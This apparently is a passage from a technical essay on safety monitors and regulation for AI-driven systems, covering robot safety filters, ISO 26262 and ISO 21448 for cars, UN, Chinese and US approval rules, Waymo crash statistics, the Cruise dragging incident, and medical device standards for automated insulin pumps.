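Its designers put surprising effort into keeping it from acting. They required it, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. It must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

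The designers also measured when an intervention would annoy pilots. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then decided that the system should intervene only when the plane was less than 1.5 seconds from the point where a recovery would just scrape the ground. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Uber's engineers turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking while their software was driving, so a monitor that interferes too much may end up being turned off.

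### Filters on learned robot controllers

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) added a barrier-function safety filter to one such model, π0.5, without retraining it. The filter builds its barrier from perception data as the robot moves, and protects the whole arm and any object the robot is holding. They tested it on SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to a standard set of robot tasks.

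The filter raised the collision avoidance rate from 23.1% to 91.2%, though the robot still failed to avoid a collision in about one benchmark episode in 11. The robot also completed more tasks with the filter, perhaps because collisions can spoil a task, so a filter doesn't necessarily reduce performance. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter in real time on a physical arm among moving obstacles and people.

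*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports a smaller improvement for its own filter in a comparison with the unfiltered model and two other filters, OSCBF and AEGIS.

| System | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65.62% | 62.93% | 29.35% |
| OSCBF | 48.96% | 65.17% | 41.88% |
| New filter | 27.27% | 61.38% | 50.43% |

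AEGIS had collisions in 35.74% of episodes. With no filter, more than half of the completed tasks included a collision. The new filter reduced that share to about 18%. Its effect on task completion is less certain. The completion rate fell by 1.55 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but the test also could not establish that the two rates were within three points of each other.

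The results also depend on what counts as a collision. If only episodes with a recorded contact between the robot and the hazard count, the collision rate across six test conditions falls from 53.85% without a filter to 13.17% with the new one. On either measure, the filter makes the robot much safer, but still far less reliable than even SIL 1 requires.

A barrier condition guarantees safety only if the filter has the right positions, shapes and movements. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested how much this matters by giving some filters the true state of the simulated world and others only images and language, then running each on the same 50 scenes per task. The filters with the true state consistently completed more tasks, with similar or lower collision rates. The filters with only images and language still had high collision rates on two tasks, one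 grabbing and one wiping. With only 50 scenes, a measured rate of 50% could be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction. No filter in a real workplace will have the true state, so a manufacturer seeking safety credit for one would have to provide evidence for its perception as well as its mathematics.

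## Road vehicles: from ISO 26262 to approval of automated driving

A car maker that adds a monitor to an AI driver has to decide how dependable the monitor must be, and engineers use ISO 26262 to do this. The second edition, from 2018, covers cars, trucks, buses and motorcycles, and remains in force while ISO works on a third. The standard deals only with harm from malfunctions. Each safety requirement gets an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest.

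### Rating an unwanted emergency stop

Engineers rate the combination of a malfunction and a driving situation on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive). Exposure, from E0 to E4, measures how often the car is in that situation, and E4 means more than about 10% of its operating time. Controllability, from C0 to C3, measures how likely the driver or other people are to avoid the harm. C1 means at least 99% of them would avoid it, and C3 means fewer than 90% would.

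ISO 26262 has a table that turns the ratings into an ASIL. Adding the three numbers gives the same answers, as long as none of them is zero:

| Sum of the ratings | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM (ordinary quality management is enough) |

Suppose a car on a motorway at 120 km/h (33 m/s) suddenly brakes at 8 m/s² for no reason. The driver one second behind takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes equally hard. When the second driver starts braking, the first car is 12 m/s slower and the gap has shrunk from 33 m to 24 m. The gap keeps shrinking at 12 m/s, so about two seconds later the second car hits the first at a relative speed of 43 km/h.

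A lorry would hit harder, because it's heavier and brakes less well, so S3 is a reasonable rating. Many cars spend more than 10% of their time in fast traffic (E4), and few drivers that close behind could avoid the crash (C3). The three ratings add up to 10, so preventing this malfunction is an ASIL D requirement. Another team might argue that somebody follows that closely less than 10% of the time, choose E3 and arrive at ASIL C.

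Engineers can also add a separate limiter that ends any unwanted braking after half a second. The car would then lose only 4 m/s, and the driver behind would still have 28 m of road left when they reacted. Almost all drivers would avoid a collision, and the few collisions would be minor. S1, E4 and C1 add up to 6, so the rest of the braking software would need only QM. But the ASIL D requirement would move to the limiter, which must also distinguish unwanted braking from a real emergency so that it doesn't release the brakes when a child is in the road.

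For an ASIL D requirement, the target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour, and for ASIL B and C it is fewer than 10⁻⁷. As in IEC 61508, these targets apply only to hardware, and for software the ASIL determines which development methods, reviews and tests engineers must use.

### When nobody is driving

Removing the driver hardly affects the braking example, because the person who has to react is in the car behind. Removing the driver matters much more for a steering fault that slowly pulls the car towards the next lane. An attentive driver would correct this almost every time, so engineers might choose S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B. In an empty robotaxi, nobody can correct it. Other road users might get out of the way, but engineers can't count on that, so the rating becomes C3 and the same steering hardware must now meet ASIL D.

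Many ordinary car parts have relatively low ASILs because their designers assumed that a driver would deal with a failure. A company that converts such a car into a robotaxi therefore has to redo the analysis, even for parts it doesn't change. A human operator justifies the lower rating only if they are watching the road, which Uber's operator in Tempe was not doing.

### Splitting a requirement between the AI and its monitor

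Engineers may split a safety requirement between two redundant elements and develop one or both to a lower grade. ISO 26262 calls this ASIL decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can become C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM. Engineers keep the original grade in brackets, so the last pair is written D(D) and QM(D).

Of these splits, D plus QM suits an AI planner because the manufacturer makes no integrity claim for the planner, and the monitor meets the whole requirement at ASIL D. This is the Simplex architecture from the previous section, written in the car industry's notation.

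The split is valid only if each element could meet the original requirement by itself. This is feasible for unwanted braking, since a monitor with its own radar could check whether there is anything to brake for. A failure to brake is much harder to cover, because the monitor would have to detect a pedestrian without help from the planner. If the planner's neural network is the only component that detects pedestrians, the monitor isn't redundant and the requirement can't be split.

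Engineers also have to show that the two elements are independent. They must rule out common causes of failure, such as heavy rain that blinds both sensors, and faults that spread from one element to the other, as when the planner overwrites the monitor's memory. If both elements run on one chip, the mechanisms that separate them need ASIL D evidence too.

After decomposition, the hardware target still applies in full to the two elements together. Counting B plus B as D is a convention, not a mathematical result. It rests on the idea that two carefully developed and different elements rarely share a mistake, but two networks trained on the same images may well share many.

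### Harm without a fault

A car can hit somebody even when its brakes, chips and software all work as designed, for example because a low sun dazzled its camera. ISO 26262 doesn't apply in that case, because nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, fills this gap by addressing the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm from a function that isn't good enough for the situation, and from misuse that the manufacturer could have foreseen. Uber's fatal crash is an example of this kind of harm, since the car's systems recorded no failures on that trip.

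Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions such as low sun. They classify scenarios as safe or unsafe, and as known or unknown. For a known unsafe scenario, they can improve the design or narrow the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car may drive itself. Unknown unsafe scenarios are harder to address because engineers have to search for them without knowing what they look like.

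Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out a search of this kind in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, testing Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. (A Level 3 car drives itself but may ask a person to take over. A Level 4 car needs nobody within its operational design domain.) Autoware.Universe showed 6 of the 14 competencies tested and had about three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human average. The tests also found several previously unknown unsafe scenarios. We shouldn't apply these numbers to commercial robotaxis, but the results suggest that an outside examiner can find serious weaknesses before a car reaches the road.

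Regulators have also begun to use the idea of insufficiency. On 8 July 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to developers about driverless cars that had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the agency called this a "functional insufficiency" rather than a rare edge case. The letter did not set a performance standard.

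Three other documents fill gaps that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 leave between them.

| What ISO 26262 leaves out | Document | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without any fault | ISO 21448 | First, 2022 |
| Special features of AI elements | ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 |
| The safety case for a vehicle without a human driver | UL 4600 | Third, 2023 |
| Design and validation of a whole automated driving system | ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 |

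ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues when an industry needs a document sooner than a full standard can be finished. It extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI elements and extends ISO 21448 to cover their insufficiencies. It also covers AI that ISO 21448 doesn't, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance but doesn't need to interpret the car's surroundings. It gives engineers a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a method for deriving safety requirements, and guidance on data, testing and retraining.

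ISO doesn't give manufacturers a threshold for AI safety. It explains that AI has too many applications, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk, so each manufacturer has to build its own safety argument. ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient for some AI, the kind that corresponds to Class I in TR 5469. A pedestrian detector would normally need work beyond ISO 26262.

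UL 4600, from the US standards organization UL, focuses on the safety case. It lists many subjects that the safety case must address, from sensor faults to passengers' behaviour, and requires independent assessment. It also calls for indicators that show whether the safety case's assumptions still hold once the vehicles are in service. For example, a manufacturer that claimed its cars lose track of a cyclist less than once in 10,000 encounters would have to keep counting how often this happens. UL 4600 does not prescribe a particular technology or set a minimum level of driving performance.

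ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification that combines these pieces for a complete automated driving system. It covers design, verification and validation, and one annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. Regulators decide whether a manufacturer may sell a car, and following all of these documents does not guarantee their permission.

### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two closely related texts on automated driving, with the United States, China, Japan and Europe voting in favour, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that one, a UN Regulation, binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, which recognize one another's approvals. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, is a template for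 a wider group of countries, including the United States and China, each of which decides separately whether to use it.

The binding text is still a draft. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to "draft UN Regulation No. [185]". Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), it had been expected to enter into force about a month after the vote. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

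Both UN texts require a safety case and a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for managing safety from development until the last car leaves service. Auditors check the procedures. The type-approval authority reviews the safety case under the UN Regulation, and a designated assessor may do so under the other text. Later sections cover the requirements for cybersecurity and software updates.

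The manufacturer begins with the operational design domain. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft Global Technical Regulation, the domain must cover road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, among other things. Engineers then derive scenarios from the domain.

A scenario in which a van cuts in front of the car has 80,000 versions if engineers test 20 speeds for the car, 20 gaps, ten values for how sharply the van moves over, five road surfaces and four kinds of light. They could never run them all on a track, so most testing has to happen in simulation.

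The authorities then need evidence that the simulation is accurate. Engineers might repeat 50 of the 80,000 runs on a track and compare the results. If the simulated car stops 3 m short of the van and the real one only 1 m short, the simulation overstates the gap by 2 m, and any simulated run with less than 2 m to spare no longer counts as a pass. Under the UN texts, regulators assess whether test environments are credible and can demand demonstrations or further tests. A proposal from June 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), adds a duty to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

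Track tests can include dangerous situations, such as a child dummy moving out from behind a parked car, but only a few. Road tests expose the vehicle to situations nobody thought to simulate, but they are slow, and engineers can't repeat an encounter exactly. The three kinds of test have different weaknesses, which is a good reason to require all of them.

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars, investigate safety-related events and report them to the authorities. Each car also carries a data recorder. These requirements matter a great deal for a learned system because the original safety case rests on assumptions about traffic that can be tested only on the road.

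### How good is "competent and careful"?

The UN texts require an automated car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but they don't quantify this standard. Sidley notes that one provision requires that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision". According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

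This approach has advantages over a fixed set of tests, which would cover a tiny fraction of situations and which developers could tune their software to pass. The same safety-case rules can also apply to a slow shuttle and a motorway lorry. But two authorities could look at similar evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves the manufacturer to explain how it determines what a competent and careful driver would do, and does not presume any single approach to be better. The manufacturer therefore helps to set the standard for its own vehicle, so a lot depends on the authority's expertise and willingness to refuse approval.

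### China's mandatory standard and its proposed number

China announced a mandatory national standard on 4 August 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 and Level 4 systems, but not automated parking, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Manufacturers must manage safety throughout a product's life and test in simulation, on test sites and on roads. A Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver is ready to take over. In January, China's representative told the UN working group that the national rule builds on the draft Global Technical Regulation and adds more detailed provisions.

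A month later China also began leading work on an international standard for automotive AI safety. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) reports that Chinese and American experts jointly head the project, with specialists from Germany, France and Japan taking part. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said the standard would turn general principles into measurable criteria. For automated driving, Li gave a maximum failure rate of one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would divide among the AI subsystems.

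That is 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the upper limit for SIL 1 and 10,000 times the ASIL D hardware target. Whether it's too lenient depends on what counts as an incident, which the project has not yet defined. If every incident were a crash, a fleet of 2,500 robotaxis that each ran 5,000 hours a year would have 1,250 crashes annually. If an incident is only an AI error that a fallback has to handle, and the fallback fails one time in 10,000, the rate of unhandled errors is 10⁻⁸ per hour. Still, a published target would give manufacturers and critics something definite to debate, which ISO/PAS 8800 does not.

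### The American approach: sell first, check afterwards

US manufacturers certify their own cars against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no federal authority approves a model before sale. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these standards mainly assume a human driver, and that NHTSA deals with automated vehicles through investigations and recalls. NHTSA is now removing that assumption from some of the standards. In March 2026, for example, it proposed to exempt driverless cars without manual controls from the rules on windscreen wipers.

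A company whose car doesn't meet the existing standards can apply for an exemption. In July 2026 NHTSA allowed Zoox, a robotaxi company, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Under its new approach, the agency can change the operating conditions as the driving software develops, so a company might start with a small, slow service and expand later.

Tesla took the other route with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The company certified the car as compliant and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the data behind that certification, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). One question is how far Tesla relied on its own decision that certain standards don't apply to such a car. In Europe, an authority would have to decide whether they apply before the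 first sale.

Checking afterwards works only if the regulator learns about problems quickly. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA. Between June and the end of 2025, it received 517 reports about automated driving systems and 787 about advanced driver assistance. Follow-up on crash reports had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. The report counts don't give crash rates, because companies don't report how far their vehicles drove.

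NHTSA started work in March 2026 on performance requirements for automated driving. US law requires such standards to be objective, with tests that let a manufacturer confirm that its vehicle passes. A safety case doesn't easily meet that requirement because it is a matter of judgement. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* describes a bill introduced in February that would nevertheless require one. Objective tests could cover a minimum set of skills, with a safety case for everything else.

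### 275 million miles

A company's automated fleet would have to drive a very long way before its safety record could replace much of this argument. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated the distance. US traffic was then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is the 3/T rule applied to distance. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

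Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has now driven nearly that far. It lists about 271 million miles without a human driver in five US cities up to June 2026. But those miles don't pass RAND's test, because people have died in crashes that involved Waymo cars. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo can't reasonably be blamed for that crash, but it still counts because human death rates include such crashes too. With one death counted, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

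Injuries and airbag deployments are much more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to detect a difference. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's newer totals cover all crash types.

| Evidence | Miles | Outcome | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
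| Peer-reviewed study, intersection crashes | 56.7 million | Any reported injury | 96% (interval 87–99%) |
| Peer-reviewed study, intersection crashes | 56.7 million | Airbag deployment | 91% (interval 76–98%) |
| Company totals, all crashes | 271 million | Serious injury or worse | 95% (roughly 85–99%) |
| Company totals, all crashes | 271 million | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% (roughly 78–86%) |

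The rough intervals in the last two rows are based on Waymo's counts. If 55 fewer serious crashes is a 95% reduction, Waymo's vehicles had about three where human drivers would have had 58. If crashes occur independently, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average between about 0.6 and 8.8. This range doesn't include uncertainty in the human benchmark, but even at 8.8 crashes, the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high to eliminate the advantage.

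Insurance claims support the same conclusion. A study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, summarized in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the general driving population. The reduction was 90% compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance, so Waymo's advantage doesn't come mainly from driving newer vehicles.

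Critics point out that Waymo produced much of this research itself, although federal authorities receive its crash reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across every company that files reports, so it doesn't rely on company mileage. Its results agree with Waymo's on intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but without mileage it can't show how often cars crash.

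A more serious objection, which Quartz (2026) reports from analysts, is that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The figures are therefore very weak evidence of how the cars would perform on a snowy mountain road, and they are no evidence about another company's software. Waymo has also changed its software repeatedly over those miles, so the total covers a series of versions, not just the current one.

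The comparison is also with average drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The UN texts use a higher standard, that of a competent and careful driver. I think the evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do in the same cities, but it doesn't yet show how they compare with careful drivers or whether they cause fewer deaths.

### The car that pulled over

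A good average can also hide a dangerous response to a rare event. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

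The second movement was a planned safety manoeuvre. After some collisions, the car was supposed to leave the traffic lane and stop at the roadside, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact, for which its programmed response was to pull over. A side camera captured the woman's legs, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked her as a person.

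Pulling over is usually sensible, but only if the system has established that nobody is under or beside the car. A monitor that checked only for a clear path to the kerb would have allowed the manoeuvre. The safe state here was to stay still, and the software needed correct information about the collision to select it.

The ASIL method might not have given this hazard much attention either. Moving off with a person under the car rates S3 and C3, but the situation is so rare that engineers would probably choose E1, and the sum of 7 gives only ASIL A. The error was also arguably an insufficiency of perception, which would put it under ISO 21448 as much as ISO 26262. Under either standard, engineers would have to treat the fallback as a possible source of harm and ask what happens if the car has misunderstood the crash.

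California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. In November the company recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would remain stopped after a crash like this one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

The UN's reporting rules may miss milder versions of the same problem. Manufacturers must report when a car fails to reach a "mitigated risk condition". But the engineering association SAE points out in a proposal (GlobalAutoRegs) that they don't have to report a car that stops in an unsafe place or causes conflicts on the way there. An injury like the one in San Francisco would presumably be reportable anyway, but a car that swerved across a cyclist's path to reach the kerb, without hitting the cyclist, might never appear in the data.

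## Medical devices: risk management, software classes and clinical evidence

Medical device standards have no counterpart to the SIL or the ASIL. Those grades suit equipment that is safe when switched off, such as a robot arm. An insulin pump that delivers no insulin can kill its user within days. A manufacturer therefore has to weigh the harm a device may do against its benefit to the same patient, and a failure rate alone is not enough for that comparison.

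### Weighing harm against benefit

ISO 14971, last revised in 2019, describes the risk management process. The manufacturer identifies the hazards, then the hazardous situations in which they could hurt someone. For an insulin pump, the hazardous situation might be a large overdose of insulin, and the harm might be a seizure. The manufacturer then estimates how severe the harm could be and how probable it is. The probability often combines the chance that the hazardous situation arises with the chance that it then leads to harm.

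Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a false sensor reading causes a large overdose once in 2,000 days of use, and that one in 50 of these overdoses leads to severe hypoglycaemia (blood sugar so low that the person needs somebody else's help). The probability is then 1/2,000 × 1/50, or one case in 100,000 days of use. A single user could expect one case in 274 years, so a manufacturer with 100,000 users could expect one every day.

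ISO 14971 requires each manufacturer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk and to reduce any risk that exceeds them. The manufacturer should do this through a safer design if possible, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings and training. If a risk is still too high and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer may assess whether the medical benefit outweighs it. Finally, it weighs all the remaining risks together against the benefit.

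Patients with poorly controlled blood sugar gain much more from an automated insulin pump than those whose blood sugar is already well controlled, though both accept the same risk that it might fail. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Young People with Type 1 Diabetes* describes a trial in 80 children and young people whose average blood sugar was too high. Those with automated pumps spent 8.4 hours a day longer in the target range than those who kept their usual care. The usual-care group had one case of severe hypoglycaemia and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, and the automated group had neither. These case numbers are small, but refusing these patients a pump because it might fail would clearly have had risks of its own.

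This flexibility makes devices hard to compare. Two manufacturers can set different criteria for the same hazard, and there is no agreed way to weigh hours in the target range against seizures. Buyers can at least check whether two valves have the same SIL, though a SIL is a cruder measure.

### Software classes A to C

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, grades software by how badly a failure could hurt someone, after allowing for protections outside the software.

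| Class | Worst outcome of a software failure | Main work required |
|---|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk of injury | Planning, written requirements, system tests, controlled release, maintenance, configuration management and problem resolution |
| B | Injury that isn't serious | Class A work, plus a documented architecture, checks on individual software units and integration tests |
| C | Death or serious injury | Class B work, plus a detailed design for every unit and its interfaces, and stricter criteria for checking units |

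When choosing a software class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 1. According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, manufacturers tend to overlook that this assumption is only for choosing the class. Neither the assumption nor the class is an estimate of how often the software will fail.

Software that sets insulin doses would normally be Class C. If a separate electronic limiter prevented any overdose large enough to cause serious injury, the dosing software might drop to Class B. Car makers do something similar when they assign the ASIL D requirement to a monitor, though IEC 62304 has no table of permitted splits.

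A learned model is a poor fit for Class C because a reviewer can't use its trained weights to trace how it arrived at a given dose, as they could with a detailed design.

The IEC has been trying to replace this edition, which was published in 2006 and amended in 2015. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the working group had received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 committee draft and was preparing a second one. It doesn't expect a final draft before 2028, so publication may slip to 2029.

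The draft replaces the three classes with two levels. Level I essentially replaces Class A, and Level II replaces Classes B and C, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) explains that IEC also proposes Level II for software that implements a risk control. An action gate that a manufacturer relied on to stop dangerous doses would presumably be Level II. The July 2026 working draft put its AI guidance in an annex that adds no requirements.

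### Essential performance and closed loops

IEC 60601-1 covers medical electrical equipment in general. It distinguishes basic safety, which is protection from direct physical hazards such as electric shock and burns, from essential performance. A clinical function is essential performance if losing it, or letting it degrade past limits the manufacturer has set, would create an unacceptable risk. For example, a defibrillator with good insulation and a dead battery might have basic safety, but it could not treat someone in cardiac arrest. Many types of equipment have their own part of the series. DIN's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026) lists a draft amendment to the part on cardiac defibrillators.

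For an insulin pump, essential performance would include delivering insulin within a stated accuracy and sounding an alarm when it can't. The equipment must maintain its basic safety and essential performance even with a single fault. Engineers therefore have to show what happens under each fault individually, but they don't have to show how often faults occur.

IEC 60601-1-10 adds requirements for closed-loop controllers, such as the pump's dosing algorithm. These loops are easy to get wrong because the body reacts slowly to treatment. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by 50 mg/dL. If the reading is 200 and the target is 110, the correction is (200 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.8 units. A controller that repeated this correction at every five-minute reading, without counting earlier insulin that had not yet taken effect, could deliver 12 doses in an hour, a total of 21.6 units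 instead of 1.8.

Patients also differ in their sensitivity to insulin. If one unit lowered another patient's blood sugar by 100 mg/dL, even a single 1.8-unit dose would take them from 200 to 20. Manufacturers have to characterize how the loop responds, including how far it overshoots and how long it takes to settle, and specify a fallback mode for when it can't continue.

### A sensor that reads 300

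If a pump user's blood sugar is 120 mg/dL (6.7 mmol/L) but the sensor reads 300, the algorithm, using the same target and sensitivity as for the first patient, calculates a correction of 3.8 units. That is enough insulin to lower blood sugar by 190 mg/dL, which is more than the user's actual level. Without food or help, the user could have a seizure.

The obvious protection is a limit on automatic doses. If the pump could give only one unit above the background rate every four hours, roughly as long as a dose acts, the false reading would lower blood sugar to about 70 mg/dL, which is borderline low but not immediately dangerous. The same limit would make the pump nearly useless if blood sugar really were 300, because delivering 3.8 units would take about 15 hours. The manufacturer has to choose a limit that balances these two harms. Any such limit also protects the patient only for a while,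 because the pump would give another unit four hours later if the reading were still wrong.

A plausibility check can catch a sudden error. A jump from 120 to 300 mg/dL between two readings five minutes apart is 36 mg/dL per minute, far faster than blood sugar normally changes. But if the sensor drifted upwards by 2 mg/dL per minute, it would reach 300 in an hour and a half, which would look like the rise after a large meal. Some sensors also read too high after the user takes paracetamol. The cause is chemical, so two sensors of the same kind would both read too high.

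Suspending insulin when the algorithm predicts low blood sugar is a valuable protection against ordinary overdoses. FDA treats this function as a device in its own right. Its *Product Classification* defines an "insulin suspend" controller, and in February 2026 the agency cleared MiniMed's predictive version as a software-only product (*510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026). But suspension doesn't protect against an overdose caused by a falsely high sensor reading, because it relies on the same sensor. If the sensor reads 180 too high, it will show 250 when the true value is 70, and the algorithm won't suspend insulin.

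Reverting to the background rate works once the system detects that its data are missing. The Omnipod 5 pump gives no more than its preprogrammed background insulin after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to Innolitics, a consultancy. A sensor that keeps sending plausible but wrong readings won't trigger this rule.

Two of the four protections are subject to the same fault they are supposed to guard against, and a third works only if the error is abrupt. Only the dose limit works without a correct reading. The best independent check is a finger-prick blood test, but a person has to notice that something is wrong before doing one.

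### What FDA requires of the algorithm

FDA calls this kind of dosing software an interoperable automated glycemic controller. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) records that the agency created the category in December 2019 for Tandem's Control-IQ. The agency put the category in the middle of its three risk classes, subject to "special controls". Later products can reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already there.

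Under the special controls, the controller may take readings only from sensors that FDA has cleared for the purpose, and may command only suitably cleared pumps, unless the agency accepts an alternative. It must stay safe when it receives data outside the specified limits or loses contact with the sensor or pump. The manufacturer must trace every hazard to a control and validate each control in the final design. The rules also require a record of each command and its confirmation, which is more than Microsoft's toolkit logs for a software agent. But a pump's confirmation doesn't prove that insulin reached the patient, because the tube under the skin may have come loose.

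FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets separate controls for the sensors. In the accuracy study, a sensor must never read above 180 mg/dL when the true value is below 70. This rule targets the most dangerous false highs, but a study can provide only limited evidence that a sensor avoids them. If a study contained 5,000 readings above 180 and none was wrong in this way, the 3/n rule would exclude only error rates above 0.06%. A user with 72 readings above 180 a day could still have one dangerous error about every 23 days. Errors also tend to cluster in particular sensors, so 5,000 readings from a few dozen people provide less evidence than 5,000 independent readings would.

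None of these rules sets a maximum failure rate for the algorithm. The controls instead repeatedly use the phrase "appropriate, as determined by FDA", which leaves much to the reviewers' judgment. When FDA authorized the first controller, it acknowledged that incorrect calculations and delayed insulin "can still occur", in a statement quoted by MobiHealthNews.

### Testing the user

The manufacturer must also run a human-factors study to test whether intended users can operate the device safely. In the false-reading example, the pump might display a message asking for a finger-prick test. Researchers could wake participants from a nap, show them the message, and watch whether they test their blood or silence the alarm and take more insulin.

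FDA's general guidance suggests at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If none of the 15 makes a mistake, the true error rate could still be 18%. These studies are good at finding a confusing screen, but they can't show that mistakes are rare. A manufacturer that counts on the user to catch one overdose in a hundred thousand days needs other evidence.

### Two clinical trials

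Clinical data must represent the people who will use the device. Under the special controls, the label must advise against use in children unless evidence shows that the device is safe for them. Control-IQ's trial in young children was therefore important for extending its use. Healio's *Hybrid closed-loop system boosts time in range for young children* (2023) reports that children aged two to five gained about three hours a day in the target range.

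The more recent trial, *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025), studied adults with type 2 diabetes who already used insulin. It assigned two people to Control-IQ+ for every one who kept their previous way of taking insulin. Everyone wore a glucose sensor, so the trial tested the automation rather than the sensor. Tandem conducted the study at 21 centres in the US and Canada, according to the American College of Physicians (ACP, 2025).

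| | Children aged 2–5 (2023) | Adults with type 2 diabetes (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 102 | 319 |
| Length | 13 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Time in range, automated group | 57% to 69% | 48% to 64% |
| Time in range, comparison group | 55% to 56% | 51% to 52% |
| Severe hypoglycaemia, automated group | 2 cases | 1 case |
| Severe hypoglycaemia, comparison group | 1 case | None |

The adults' average blood sugar also improved. Glycated haemoglobin, a blood measure that reflects the previous two or three months, fell by 0.9 percentage points with automation and by 0.3 without, according to U.S. Medicine's *Study Finds Beneficial AID Use Beyond Type 1 Diabetes*. The adjusted difference was 0.6 points (95% interval 0.4 to 0.8). ConsultantLive reports that the one severe case of low blood sugar ended after the patient took sugar by mouth.

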